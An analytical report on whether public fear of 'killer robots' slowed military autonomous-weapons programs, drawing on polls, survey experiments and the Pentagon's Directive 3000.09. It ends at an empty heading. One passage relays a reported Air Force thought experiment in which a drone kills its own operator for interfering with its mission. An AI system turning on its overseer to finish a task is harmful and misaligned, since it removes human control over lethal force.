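# Did Public Fear of Killer Robots Slow Military Autonomy Programs?

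## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Campaigners and journalists mostly say "killer robot". Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades, but they have bought them slowly and in small numbers. One popular explanation is that public fear made governments, especially the American government, hold back. According to this account, people who grew up with the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network named Skynet turns on humanity, dread a machine that kills on its own.

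Two other explanations compete with public fear. Military organizations may have been slow because of their own habits and buying procedures, or the weapons may not have worked well enough to be worth buying. Which explanation is right matters to anyone forecasting how fast armed forces will adopt AI, because public opinion can change in a week, much faster than a procurement system usually does.

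### Who says fear held the weapons back

In 2016 Robert Work was deputy defense secretary and a driving force behind the Pentagon's development of autonomous weapons. That October, *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (Rosenberg and Markoff, 2016), a New York Times article, quoted him as saying, "There's so much fear out there about killer robots and Skynet." The remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Work was complaining that people misunderstood what the Pentagon had in mind, which he compared to the superhero Iron Man. He did not say that fear had delayed a program, and the Pentagon's budget at the time set out $18 billion over three years for technologies that included those needed for autonomous weapons.

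Others do make the full claim. Swope (2024), in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, argued that the Pentagon and the public must get over their "Terminator" fears. Swope, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, saw American hesitancy about weapons that make lethal decisions without a human, and no such hesitancy in Russia or China. He named no program that the hesitancy had ended. In Defense News' *How the myth of ‘killer robots’ challenges AI integration* (2024), an expert blamed Hollywood for reluctance to adopt military AI. Carafano (2015), in *Let the Killer Robots Live (For Now)*, predicted that agitation for a ban could stifle legitimate research, but did not show that it had. Despite the title of his article in The Week, *Our fear of killer robots might doom us all*, James Pethokoukis was mostly worried about the economy, and he thought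 the major militaries were "unlikely to turn back".

The best-placed source is the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the secretary of defense. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the board wrote that the word "autonomy" made the press and some military leaders think of computers taking uncontrolled action, and that such concerns were "in some cases" limiting adoption. The journalist Erwin, in *Expert advice to Pentagon*, summarized this as the Pentagon letting "timidity and misconceptions" get in the way of progress. But the board was describing concern among military leaders at least as much as concern among the public. And when its chairman listed the key obstacles in his covering letter, he named poor design, uncoordinated research across the services, and the rush to send systems to war zones without time to work out how to use them, but not fear.

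Campaigners also have a reason to believe that public feeling influences governments. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that formed in October 2012 and now has more than 300 member organizations, lists "building stigma on autonomous weapons" among its activities, which is worthwhile only if stigma changes what governments do. Human Rights Watch, a leading member, argued in *Making the Case* (2016) from past disarmament treaties that a ban would work, and credited the campaign with spurring states to hold three rounds of expert talks. People who want the weapons and people who want to ban them both gain from saying that public fear is powerful, so neither group's word is strong evidence. In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, wrote that states and companies develop, test and deploy these technologies "with minimal constraint". That counts against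 the claim that public fear has slowed them, though a campaign also has a reason to stress urgency.

The source of the dread is also disputed. In a 2013 post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, quoted the writer Joshua Foust, who traced concern about autonomous weapons partly to science fiction. She doubted this because American film and television are full of likeable armed robots, from R2-D2 to the reformed Terminator of the second film. She suspected that people worry about the ethics of autonomous killing and use the Terminator as a convenient image of it. If so, officials cannot overcome the opposition by explaining that the real weapons look nothing like the film.

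### What exactly was slow

Much of the confusion comes from treating every drone as a killer robot. An uncrewed system is a vehicle or aircraft with nobody aboard, and most are steered remotely. A ground crew operates the American MQ-1 Predator, for example, and decides when to fire. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, better software and satellite guidance made the Predator reliable enough for routine use in the mid-1990s. Israel's Harpy, which dates from about the same time, is also uncrewed, but it is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area before diving on a target. It finds and destroys enemy radars by homing on their signals, and no operator picks the particular radar. That arguably makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains.

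Two other categories sit between these cases. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. With early versions of the Switchblade 600, an operator flew the munition almost to the end, then terminal guidance software steered it through the final dive to the chosen target. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself, but its operator can watch it and stop it. A familiar example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship.

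Remotely piloted drones spread quickly, but weapons that choose their own targets did not. In 2016 an Army major who managed a drone project at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told Rosenberg and Markoff that every drone the military then used required someone at a remote control. The Center for Public Integrity found that only a handful of largely autonomous weapons had been in service for long, all in limited defensive roles such as stopping missiles aimed at ships. In mid-2026 Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous weapon for attack, though the Pentagon had never directly ruled it out.

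Development continued in the meantime. By 2016 the Pentagon had tested missiles that could decide what to attack and had built ships that could track submarines over thousands of miles without human help. But adoption, meaning buying such systems in large numbers and training units to use them, lagged behind. Any explanation has to account for this gap between development and adoption.

Whether there appears to be a lag can depend on how autonomous weapons are defined. Carafano wrote in 2015 that no military had developed a weapon that decides for itself when to engage in a combat zone, but by the Pentagon's test the Harpy had been doing roughly that for twenty years. Breaking Defense (2019) reported Work's complaint that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was describing a weapon wholly unsupervised and independent of human direction. If only such weapons count, almost nothing existed to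 slow. The Pentagon's wider definition covers real weapons whose histories can be examined.

### Three explanations

Under the fear explanation, public dread of killer robots slowed autonomy programs. Under the organizational explanation, the delay came from service cultures, career incentives, and budgeting and buying procedures. Under the technical explanation, the systems were not reliable or useful enough to adopt.

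All three explanations can account for a colonel's reluctance to use autonomous weapons. A colonel who doubts that the software will tell a tank from a bus has a technical objection. One who refuses to hand over a decision because of years spent learning the importance of controlling the battlefield is following the organization's culture. Only a colonel who holds back because voters or reporters would be horrified, or who shares the public's dread, is evidence for the fear explanation. The Defense Science Board's report includes all three kinds of reluctance, so both sides can quote it.

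Whether autonomous weapons are useful enough matters as much as whether they are reliable enough. The main military argument for letting a weapon pick its own target is that enemies jam radio links, and a remotely steered drone is useless without one. Swope's case rests almost entirely on this argument. But the Defense Science Board observed in 2012 that the United States had mostly used uncrewed systems in benign environments, where nobody contested the air. A force whose links nearly always work has little reason to pay for a weapon that can operate without them.

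Reliability was also a problem. During a DARPA test on Cape Cod in the summer of 2016, a drone searching a mock village for gunmen had trouble distinguishing a minaret from an armed man. That August, General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking officer in the US military, said that a robot able to decide on its own whether to harm an adversary already existed, but added, "It's not terribly good" (quoted in Scharre, *The Terminator Dilemma*). He also said that the technology for a fully independent version was about a decade away and that the United States had no intention of building one. His estimate suggests a technical limit, while the lack of intention suggests a policy choice, and he seems to have meant both.

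### How fear could reach a weapons program

Public fear can slow a military autonomy program only if someone with power over the program acts on that fear. This could plausibly happen in five ways.

Elected politicians could cut funds or pass a ban. The campaign seeks their support, and 41 parliamentarians in eight countries signed its pledge in 2025, none of them American. Voters' feelings can also favor autonomous weapons. Pethokoukis asked which president would want to explain to a dead soldier's parents why an autonomous drone had not gone instead.

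Officials may be cautious without any instruction from politicians. BGR's *The US Army Is Working On Autonomous Weapons* passed on a report that concern over putting machines in charge of deadly weapons had led military officials to take a conservative approach that keeps a human involved. One official, Jette, warned of fighting with one hand tied behind the back. To count this caution as evidence that public fear slowed the programs, we would need to know whether the concern was the public's or the officials' own.

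Public fear can affect military programs through written rules long after the people who felt it have left. The obvious candidate for such a rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. C4ISRNET (2016) reported that the Defense Science Board thought the point most relevant to public concerns was that the directive prohibits nothing but requires a much more rigorous review. If officials added the review to calm the public, and the paperwork then discouraged program managers, fear and bureaucracy would both explain the delay. To tell whether that happened, we need to know why officials wrote the rule.

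Engineers and companies can refuse to work on military autonomy programs. Hundreds of scientists and experts signed an open letter in 2015 warning of an arms race in autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. An engineer's refusal is hard to attribute to public fear, because engineers may refuse because they know how often the software fails.

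The campaign's preferred route is a treaty, but treaties are the least likely explanation for any past delay. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. By November 2025, 46 of them had said they were ready to move toward negotiations on a new instrument. There was still no binding agreement by mid-2026, so a new treaty could have slowed purchases only if governments expected it and held off in advance.

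### What each explanation implies

The explanations lead to different expectations about when purchases slowed, what reasons officials recorded, which weapons lagged and which countries did.

| Evidence | If fear was the brake | If organizations were the brake | If technology was the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Programs stall after alarm rises and revive when it fades or a war overrides it | Programs follow budget cycles, changes of leadership and urgent wartime orders | Programs follow improvements in sensors and software |
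| Recorded reasons for cancellation | Expected reaction of press, voters, Congress or allies | Money went to crewed aircraft or ships; no service asked for the weapon | Failed tests, wrong targets, high cost for the results |
| Types of weapon | Weapons that attack people lag most, missile defenses least | Whatever threatens a service's favored jobs and platforms lags, frightening or not | Radars, missiles and ships come first; people in cluttered places come last |
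| Countries | Democracies with active campaigns lag autocracies | Large, settled forces lag everywhere; forces at war move faster | Countries with similar engineering adopt at similar times |

Some of these comparisons do little to separate the effect of public fear from the effect of technical limits. Either one would lead militaries to automate missile defense first and weapons against people last, because the targets that software recognizes most easily are also the ones people least mind a machine shooting at. Finding that order in the record is therefore weak evidence that fear slowed these programs.

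Uncontroversial kinds of autonomy are a better test. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that the services were underusing proven software for automatic takeoff and landing, route-following and return to base after a lost signal. Automatic landing has drawn no public protests. The board half suggests that the word "autonomy" may have frightened some generals away from even these functions, but service habits are a simpler explanation. Cheap drones that people steer by remote control offer a similar test. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the services. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, described its purpose as fixing an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. Vincent (2026), in *Internal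 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, likewise wrote of "technical and structural challenges" that had held up cheap drones in large numbers. If cheap, remotely steered drones lagged too, fear is needed only to explain why weapons that choose their own targets lagged more.

The campaign began in October 2012, so it cannot have ended a program that died in 2005. But timing alone cannot rule out fear, because the *Terminator* films are much older and a defender of the fear explanation can always cite them. Better evidence would be a sudden change in how much anyone cared about the outcry while the technology stayed the same. Peter Singer, a specialist on the future of war, offered Rosenberg and Markoff a parallel from the history of submarines. After the First World War, the United States helped negotiate a treaty against sinking civilian ships without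 regard for those aboard. Six hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, it ordered that kind of warfare against Japan. A government can abandon a norm within hours, but bad software takes a full development program to fix, however desperate the war.

Proponents rely on comparisons between countries, such as Work's warning in *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) of a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". These comparisons are a less clean test than they appear, because Russia and China differ from the United States in more than public opinion. Their armed forces were more centralized, which may change how commanders feel about giving a decision to software instead of a sergeant. Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly select and engage targets with no operator, in February 2025, three years into a full-scale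 war in which both sides constantly jam each other. Democracies are therefore more informative cases. Israel built the Harpy, and Ukraine has worked on drone swarms that can attack without contact with their operators. Both countries have voters and a free press, and both have enemies close by.

### Restraint that leaves no record

Public fear may have most of its effect before there is a program to cancel. An officer who expects an outcry proposes something else and does not record the reason in a memo. The obvious test of the fear explanation is to search the files of cancelled programs for worries about the public, but that search could therefore miss most of the effect.

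Officials have seen a public outcry over killer robots. Stratton and Kehrt report that the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations described a simulation in which a drone killed its own operator for interfering with its mission. Social media filled with references to Skynet, and the Air Force quickly said it had never run such a simulation and that the story was a thought experiment. Officials who watched this happen to a colleague learned from it but had no reason to write down what they learned.

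Finding no mention of public fear in a cancelled program's records is evidence that fear didn't kill it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often officials who acted from fear would have recorded it. Suppose the odds are even that fear killed a program, that officials who act from fear record the reason nine times in ten, and that officials with other motives cite the public as an excuse one time in twenty. A search that finds nothing then cuts the probability that fear was the cause from 50 percent to about 10. If fearful officials record their reason only three times in ten, the same search cuts it only to about 42 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. Even with the lower recording rate, finding nothing in the records of ten programs would cut the probability that fear killed all ten from 50 percent to under 5. That holds only if the ten results are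 independent. If officials shared a habit of keeping such reasons out of writing, the ten searches together would be little more informative than one.

A recorded mention of fear can mislead in the other direction, because a contractor has every reason to blame a program's end on an unready public rather than on a weapon that kept shooting at the wrong thing.

Missing documents therefore neither refute nor support the fear explanation. But if the explanation needs no documents and makes no other predictions, nothing could disprove it. It has to be tested against the other evidence in the table, and against cases where people showed restraint without recording why. Anduril's Altius drones are one such case. By some measures they can carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision to strike. Somebody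 has chosen not to use that autonomy, and public fear is one possible reason, though Just Security notes that such policies often stem from remaining technical limits.

Another test is to compare classified programs with open ones that used similar technology. The public cannot fear a weapon it has never heard of, so if fear slowed development, the classified programs should have moved faster. If they stalled just as often, fear looks like a poor explanation for delays in the open ones too. The comparison is hard to make from outside, and officials who worry about leaks may run a secret program as if the public will eventually learn of it.

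## Opinion polls and survey experiments

Americans have disliked the idea of autonomous weapons since pollsters first asked them about it. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) reports a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults that Charli Carpenter commissioned in May 2013, seven months after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed. Respondents were told that humans pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing weapons able to make "targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop", and were then asked how they felt about the trend toward using such weapons in war. Fifty-five percent were opposed (39 percent strongly and 16 percent somewhat), 26 percent were in favor, and 18 percent were not sure. Fifty-three percent supported a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill.

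Carpenter also tested whether the campaign's wording was frightening people. Some respondents read about "lethal robots" and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, others about "robotic weapons" and a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. The answers hardly differed, and Carpenter concluded that activists were channeling the public's worry rather than creating it. Carpenter (2013) reported in a companion post, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, that people with military ties were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all. If so, soldiers could have resisted these weapons without being influenced by public fear.

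The largest series of polls comes from Ipsos, which the campaign hired to ask the same question around the world. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, and then said how they felt about using such weapons in war. That opening may have nudged people toward disapproval, since a UN review suggests there is something to worry about. In January 2017, 56 percent of respondents across 23 countries were opposed. In late 2018, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), 61 percent were opposed across 26 countries. Opposition was again 61 percent in Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries.

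Two recent American polls used different wording. In 2025 Gallup found 48 percent against the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 percent in favor. In March 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult, commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked 2,200 adults whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own when to take a human life in war. It found 57 percent against and 29 percent in favor (ARI, *National Tracking Poll*, 2026).

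The 2017 American support figure is from Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, and the opposition figure is calculated from the seven-point rise that Human Rights Watch reported for the next poll.

| Date | Pollster or author | Question | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Carpenter | Trend toward using them in war | 26% | 55% | 18% |
| January 2017 | Ipsos | Using them in war | 34% | about 45% | about 21% |
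| Late 2018 | Human Rights Watch | Using them in war | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 2025 | Gallup | US development of them | 39% | 48% | about 13% |
| March 2026 | ARI | Letting them decide to kill | 29% | 57% | 14% |

Opposition stayed between 45 and 57 percent for thirteen years. Much of the variation probably reflects question wording, because "take a human life" is a harsher phrase than "development". The polls don't appear to show a temporary surge of alarm that could have frightened officials.

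### How far the answers move

A person can oppose autonomous weapons in principle and still accept a particular one. The clearest evidence is a survey that Ipsos ran in early 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked respondents to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The most autonomous use, an AI-controlled defense system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, received the lowest rating in every country. Yet the American average was 4.31, slightly above the midpoint of 4, and Britain was the only country where the average fell below it.

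The same Americans agreed, with an average of 6.05 out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Taken literally, that principle rules out the defense system. Perhaps the word "defense" reassured them, or "enemy units" made them think of tanks rather than people. A program manager defending a real weapon would describe something closer to the system than to the principle.

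Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, had studied this gap ten years earlier. Carpenter had asked about the weapons without context, and Horowitz wanted to know what happened when people also heard a reason for having them. In the experiments behind Horowitz (2016), *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, one group answered a plain question. Other groups answered the same question with one added piece of information, such as that foreign countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, or that the weapons would protect American troops. Some people read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were no more effective. Because only the added information differed, comparing each of these groups with the first measured the effect of that information.

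The plain question produced opposition much like the majority opposition Carpenter found. The threat of foreign development made respondents significantly more willing to develop the weapons, and the prospect of protecting troops made respondents much more willing to use them. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, called this opposition "contextual". His respondents were a convenience sample, so the direction of the shifts is more reliable than their size.

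Surveys with broader samples suggest that foreign competition raises support by about 15 points, enough to turn a minority into a majority or a plurality. In Gallup's poll, support rose from 39 to 53 percent when respondents imagined other countries developing the weapons first. Brookings had found much the same among American internet users in 2018, when 30 percent wanted AI developed for warfare and 45 percent did if adversaries were already doing it. Opposition fell from 39 to 25 percent. As Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) pointed out, American defense officials already talk about AI as a race with China, so they can remind the public of foreign competition whenever they like.

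In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given his respondents reasons to favor the weapons but none to fear them. Horowitz answered that her survey had already shown opposition, and he wanted to test how well it held up against arguments for the weapons. That is a fair reason for the design, but it limits what he can conclude. In a real controversy, voters would also hear from campaigners against the weapons, and might learn of a destroyed school bus in the same week as a Chinese drone swarm.

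Later experiments filled that gap by telling people about the weapons' possible drawbacks. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested three worries on a large American sample: that the weapons would make mistakes, that nobody would be responsible for the harm, and that dying at the hands of a machine is undignified. Beliefs about how often the weapons err compared with human-operated ones significantly affected opinion. The evidence for the dignity worry was limited. The three then worked with Anja Dahlmann on an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, published as *Mind over Metal*. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group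 or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

These results are in tension with the reasons people give when asked. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019), 66 percent of opponents chose the statement that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, while only 45 percent chose technical failures. But the moral statement was on a ready-made list in a poll that the campaign had paid for, and ticking a box takes little effort. An experiment that varies the facts and measures whether opinion changes gives better evidence of what the opinion depends on.

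If error rates matter this much, part of the fear of killer robots is doubt about whether the weapons work. That doubt would shrink among the public and engineers alike as the software improved, but some moral opposition would remain. In the 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues, principled rejection of lethal autonomy predicted lower ratings for the autonomous defense system, though a belief that AI benefits society predicted higher ones about four times as strongly. Fear of AI was distinct from opposition to arming it. People who thought AI was dangerous were slightly more favorable to its military use, which the researchers had not expected. These respondents may reason that their own side needs to have a dangerous technology.

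### Did science fiction do it?

Some officials blame the *Terminator* films for public opposition to autonomous weapons. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the influence of such films in a survey experiment published in 2018 as *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* They asked Americans which films about armed artificial intelligence they had seen, and reminded some of them of such films before asking about autonomous weapons. People who had seen more of the frightening films were more opposed, and the reminder increased opposition among the heaviest viewers. The results partly support the officials' claim, but the link with viewing habits is only a correlation. People who already distrust armed machines may enjoy films that match their views, and a reminder that works mainly on devoted fans cannot explain why half the country is opposed.

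India is a harder case for the film theory. In January 2023 Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan had YouGov survey 510 Indians in English, for a chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Most respondents knew stories in which AI weapons give one side dominance or rise up against their makers. Many named the Indian film *Robot*, in which a scientist builds an android for the army and a rival turns it into a killer that copies itself. Fifty-seven percent said popular culture had influenced their thinking on regulating such weapons. Asked how, half said they did not know, and another 15 percent gave unusable replies, some pasted from the internet.

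India was the most favorable to autonomous weapons of the countries Ipsos polled. Half of its respondents supported them in 2018, and 56 percent did two years later. The Indian samples lean toward educated, connected people, so they don't represent the whole country. But they show that people can know the frightening stories well and still want the weapons. Bode and Mohan suggest that border conflicts with India's neighbors may influence opinion there more than those stories do.

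### Whether voters cared

Polls record the opinions people state, but not whether congressional aides or program managers heard them. Jungherr and colleagues state that they did not observe how policymakers turn attitudes into policy. Public opposition is likely to put pressure on officials if voters consider the issue important enough to act on, or if officials expect that they soon will.

The evidence that voters ranked autonomous weapons high among political issues is poor. Horowitz wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "are not a hot button issue for the American public". He thought many poll answers might be what the political scientist John Zaller calls non-attitudes, opinions that people form on the spot because a pollster asks for one. The share of Americans who were unsure, 18 percent in 2013 and 24 percent in 2018, is consistent with this. In the 2026 survey, 22 percent did not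 rate the autonomous defense system.

Opposition abroad also moved further than settled convictions normally would in under two years. Between the 2017 and 2018 polls, it rose by 24 points in China and fell by 10 in Russia, with no obvious event to explain either change. Ipsos had slightly revised the question in between, and its samples in both countries came from the better-off, connected part of the population.

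In 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, asked a national sample of Americans about thirteen problems that AI might cause, including autonomous weapons. The questions and answers are in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*. People rated surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy as the most likely problems and the most important to manage, ahead of autonomous weapons.

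However, strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 39 percent to 10 in 2013 and by 46 to 15 in 2026. Even when the public is quiet, a cautious official might worry that those opponents would start paying attention after a machine killed the wrong people. Public fear could therefore have influenced officials when hardly anyone was writing to Congress. Polls cannot rule this out, but evidence of what officials expected has to come from the officials themselves.

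The issue reached the news in February 2026 through the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults that the think tank commissioned during the dispute. Fifty-three percent said AI companies should be free to restrict how their technology is used, with surveillance and autonomous weapons given as examples, while 29 percent said companies should give the military full access. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans sided with the companies. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reported a March survey of 1,541 registered voters, nearly half of whom sided with Anthropic against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

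The questions mix surveillance with weapons, and domestic surveillance may explain most of the opposition to the Pentagon. Even so, when the subject was most visible, more of the public opposed the Pentagon than supported it, and the Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### When concern rose and when programs stalled

The earliest setbacks to military autonomy programs predate the surveys described here. The Navy withdrew an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which searched for its own target at sea, in the 1990s. The Air Force gave up LOCAAS, a small munition meant to hunt for vehicles autonomously, in 2005. There was also no campaign against such weapons then, so anyone who attributes these decisions to public fear has to infer that fear from film ticket sales.

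Carpenter's poll found 55 percent of respondents opposed to autonomous weapons in 2013, and Ipsos found about 45 percent opposed in 2017. Between the two polls, in early 2016, the Navy turned its planned carrier-based surveillance and strike drone into a refueling tanker. The polls worded their questions differently, so they don't prove that opposition fell, but they give no sign that growing opposition pushed the Navy to make the change. In any case, the drone was not designed to choose its own targets.

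The only clear opportunity to see concern rise in polls by the same company is between January 2017 and the end of 2018, when American opposition rose by 7 points and support fell by 10. Ipsos put the margin of error for a national sample of 1,000 at about 5 points after weighting, so the margin for a difference between two such samples is about 7. The rise in opposition is therefore about as large as chance could plausibly produce, and the fall in support is somewhat larger. If public concern slowed military programs, American programs should have slowed around then. But when Human Rights Watch announced the 2018 results, it listed the United States among the countries "investing significantly" in weapons with decreasing human control.

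Differences between countries also don't support the fear explanation. In the 2018 poll, opposition was higher in Russia (59 percent) and China (60 percent) than in the United States (52 percent). Opposition in South Korea was among the highest, at 74 percent, yet its government joined Russia, Israel and the United States in refusing to support negotiations on a treaty. The Russian and Chinese governments could ignore public opinion because people there have little power over the armed forces, but South Korea's government ignored it too, even though voters can remove it.

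In March 2026 opposition among Americans was 57 percent, the highest figure in the table, and six months later Hegseth announced the new Autonomous Warfare Command. If rivalry with China had overridden the public's reluctance by then, as Horowitz's experiment predicts, it could also have done so during most of the years in which fear is supposed to have held the weapons back. Robert Work was already warning of less scrupulous competitors in 2016, and the Brookings respondents changed their minds on hearing of them in 2018.

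## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

If public fear slowed American weapons programs through a written rule, the rule was Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued on November 21, 2012, and reissued on January 25, 2023. The directive sorts weapons according to what the operator decides, and sends some of them to senior officials for approval. It does not forbid weapons that fire without a human decision, though many people, including some generals, think it does.

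### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A drone that flies itself, tracks a tank and times its own dive is still semi-autonomous as long as an operator chose the tank.

The operator may also choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not qualify, so a munition sent to destroy any enemy tank it finds in a valley is autonomous. Just Security describes an in-between case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one under the original order.

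Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. A weapon's category therefore depends partly on how people use it. It also depends on intent, because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only what an operator has picked. Anduril's Altius drones, which reportedly wait for an operator's decision to strike, could stay semi-autonomous on that basis.

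The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes mines, although a mine goes off without an operator choosing its victim.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon the directive covers must leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The phrase is deliberately vague. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats told the United Nations that the right level of judgment varies with the environment in which the weapon operates. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government white paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that suits every context. The primer adds that human judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and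 why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

On this reading, a commander who chooses where and when to send a munition, and knows how it selects targets, may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody sees the target before it is hit. The American delegation has defended this flexibility in UN treaty talks, where, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, it prefers flexible levels of judgment to rigid new standards.

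The directive's vagueness helps program managers because reviewers cannot reject a weapon merely for lacking a button to approve each shot. But it also keeps managers from knowing in advance how much human judgment will satisfy the reviewers.

### Exemptions and senior review

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
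- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at materiel, meaning equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that disables a drone's electronics.

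Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development begins. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

Formal development of a major program begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product it means to buy. For smaller programs, it begins after a preliminary design review, when the riskiest technology has matured. Fielding means putting the weapon into operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A laboratory can therefore design an autonomous weapon, build a prototype and demonstrate it to generals before anyone needs the senior officials' permission.

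The reviewers check seven things at each stage, and before development they look mainly at designs and plans. Among other requirements, the weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for input. The design and the plan for using it must account for risks to anyone who is not a target. The program also needs safeguards against tampering and hacking, a plan for realistic tests against an enemy who fights back, and a preliminary legal review. Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's ethical principles for AI.

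Before a weapon is fielded, trained operators must have demonstrated that they can exercise judgment with the actual controls, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the battlefield or the data that could cause failures. The risk of hitting the wrong thing must be acceptable, but the definitions state that this does not mean avoiding all risk by "never engaging targets".

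If the need is urgent, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. A waiver does not lift the separate requirements for testing and legal review of every weapon the directive covers. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver.

### Two weapons in the procedure

Suppose the Army wants a gun that shoots down small drones attacking a base, and a loitering munition that circles over enemy trenches and dives on soldiers. Both would choose their own targets, and an operator could watch and stop either one.

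| Step | Counter-drone gun at a staffed base | Munition that hunts soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | Software | Software |
| Has an earlier review already covered it? | No | No |
| Does it defend a staffed base against sudden attack, firing only at materiel? | Yes | No |
| Senior review | None | Before development and again before fielding |
| Other duties | Written record of the exemption, testing, legal review, trained operators | Testing, legal review, trained operators, and proof for the reviewers |

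The gun's exemption is narrow. The gun would need senior review if its designers added a mode for firing at people who climb the fence, if the operator lost the ability to stop it, or if the Army used it to guard a depot where nobody works.

Because the weapon has to comply with the law of war, the munition's team would have to persuade the reviewers that the software can tell a soldier from a farmer, and perhaps a fighting soldier from a surrendering one. Approval would cover only the version and uses they had reviewed. If the Army later wanted to use the munition in cities, or changed its algorithms substantially, the team would need a new approval before developing the modified version and another before fielding it.

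The team can avoid the six signatures by removing the autonomous mode and having an operator select each soldier as a target on a screen. The munition then becomes semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. As long as the radio link works, this adds little work for the operator, so a sensible program manager might choose it to avoid the review process, not out of fear of autonomous weapons.

### Did fear produce it?

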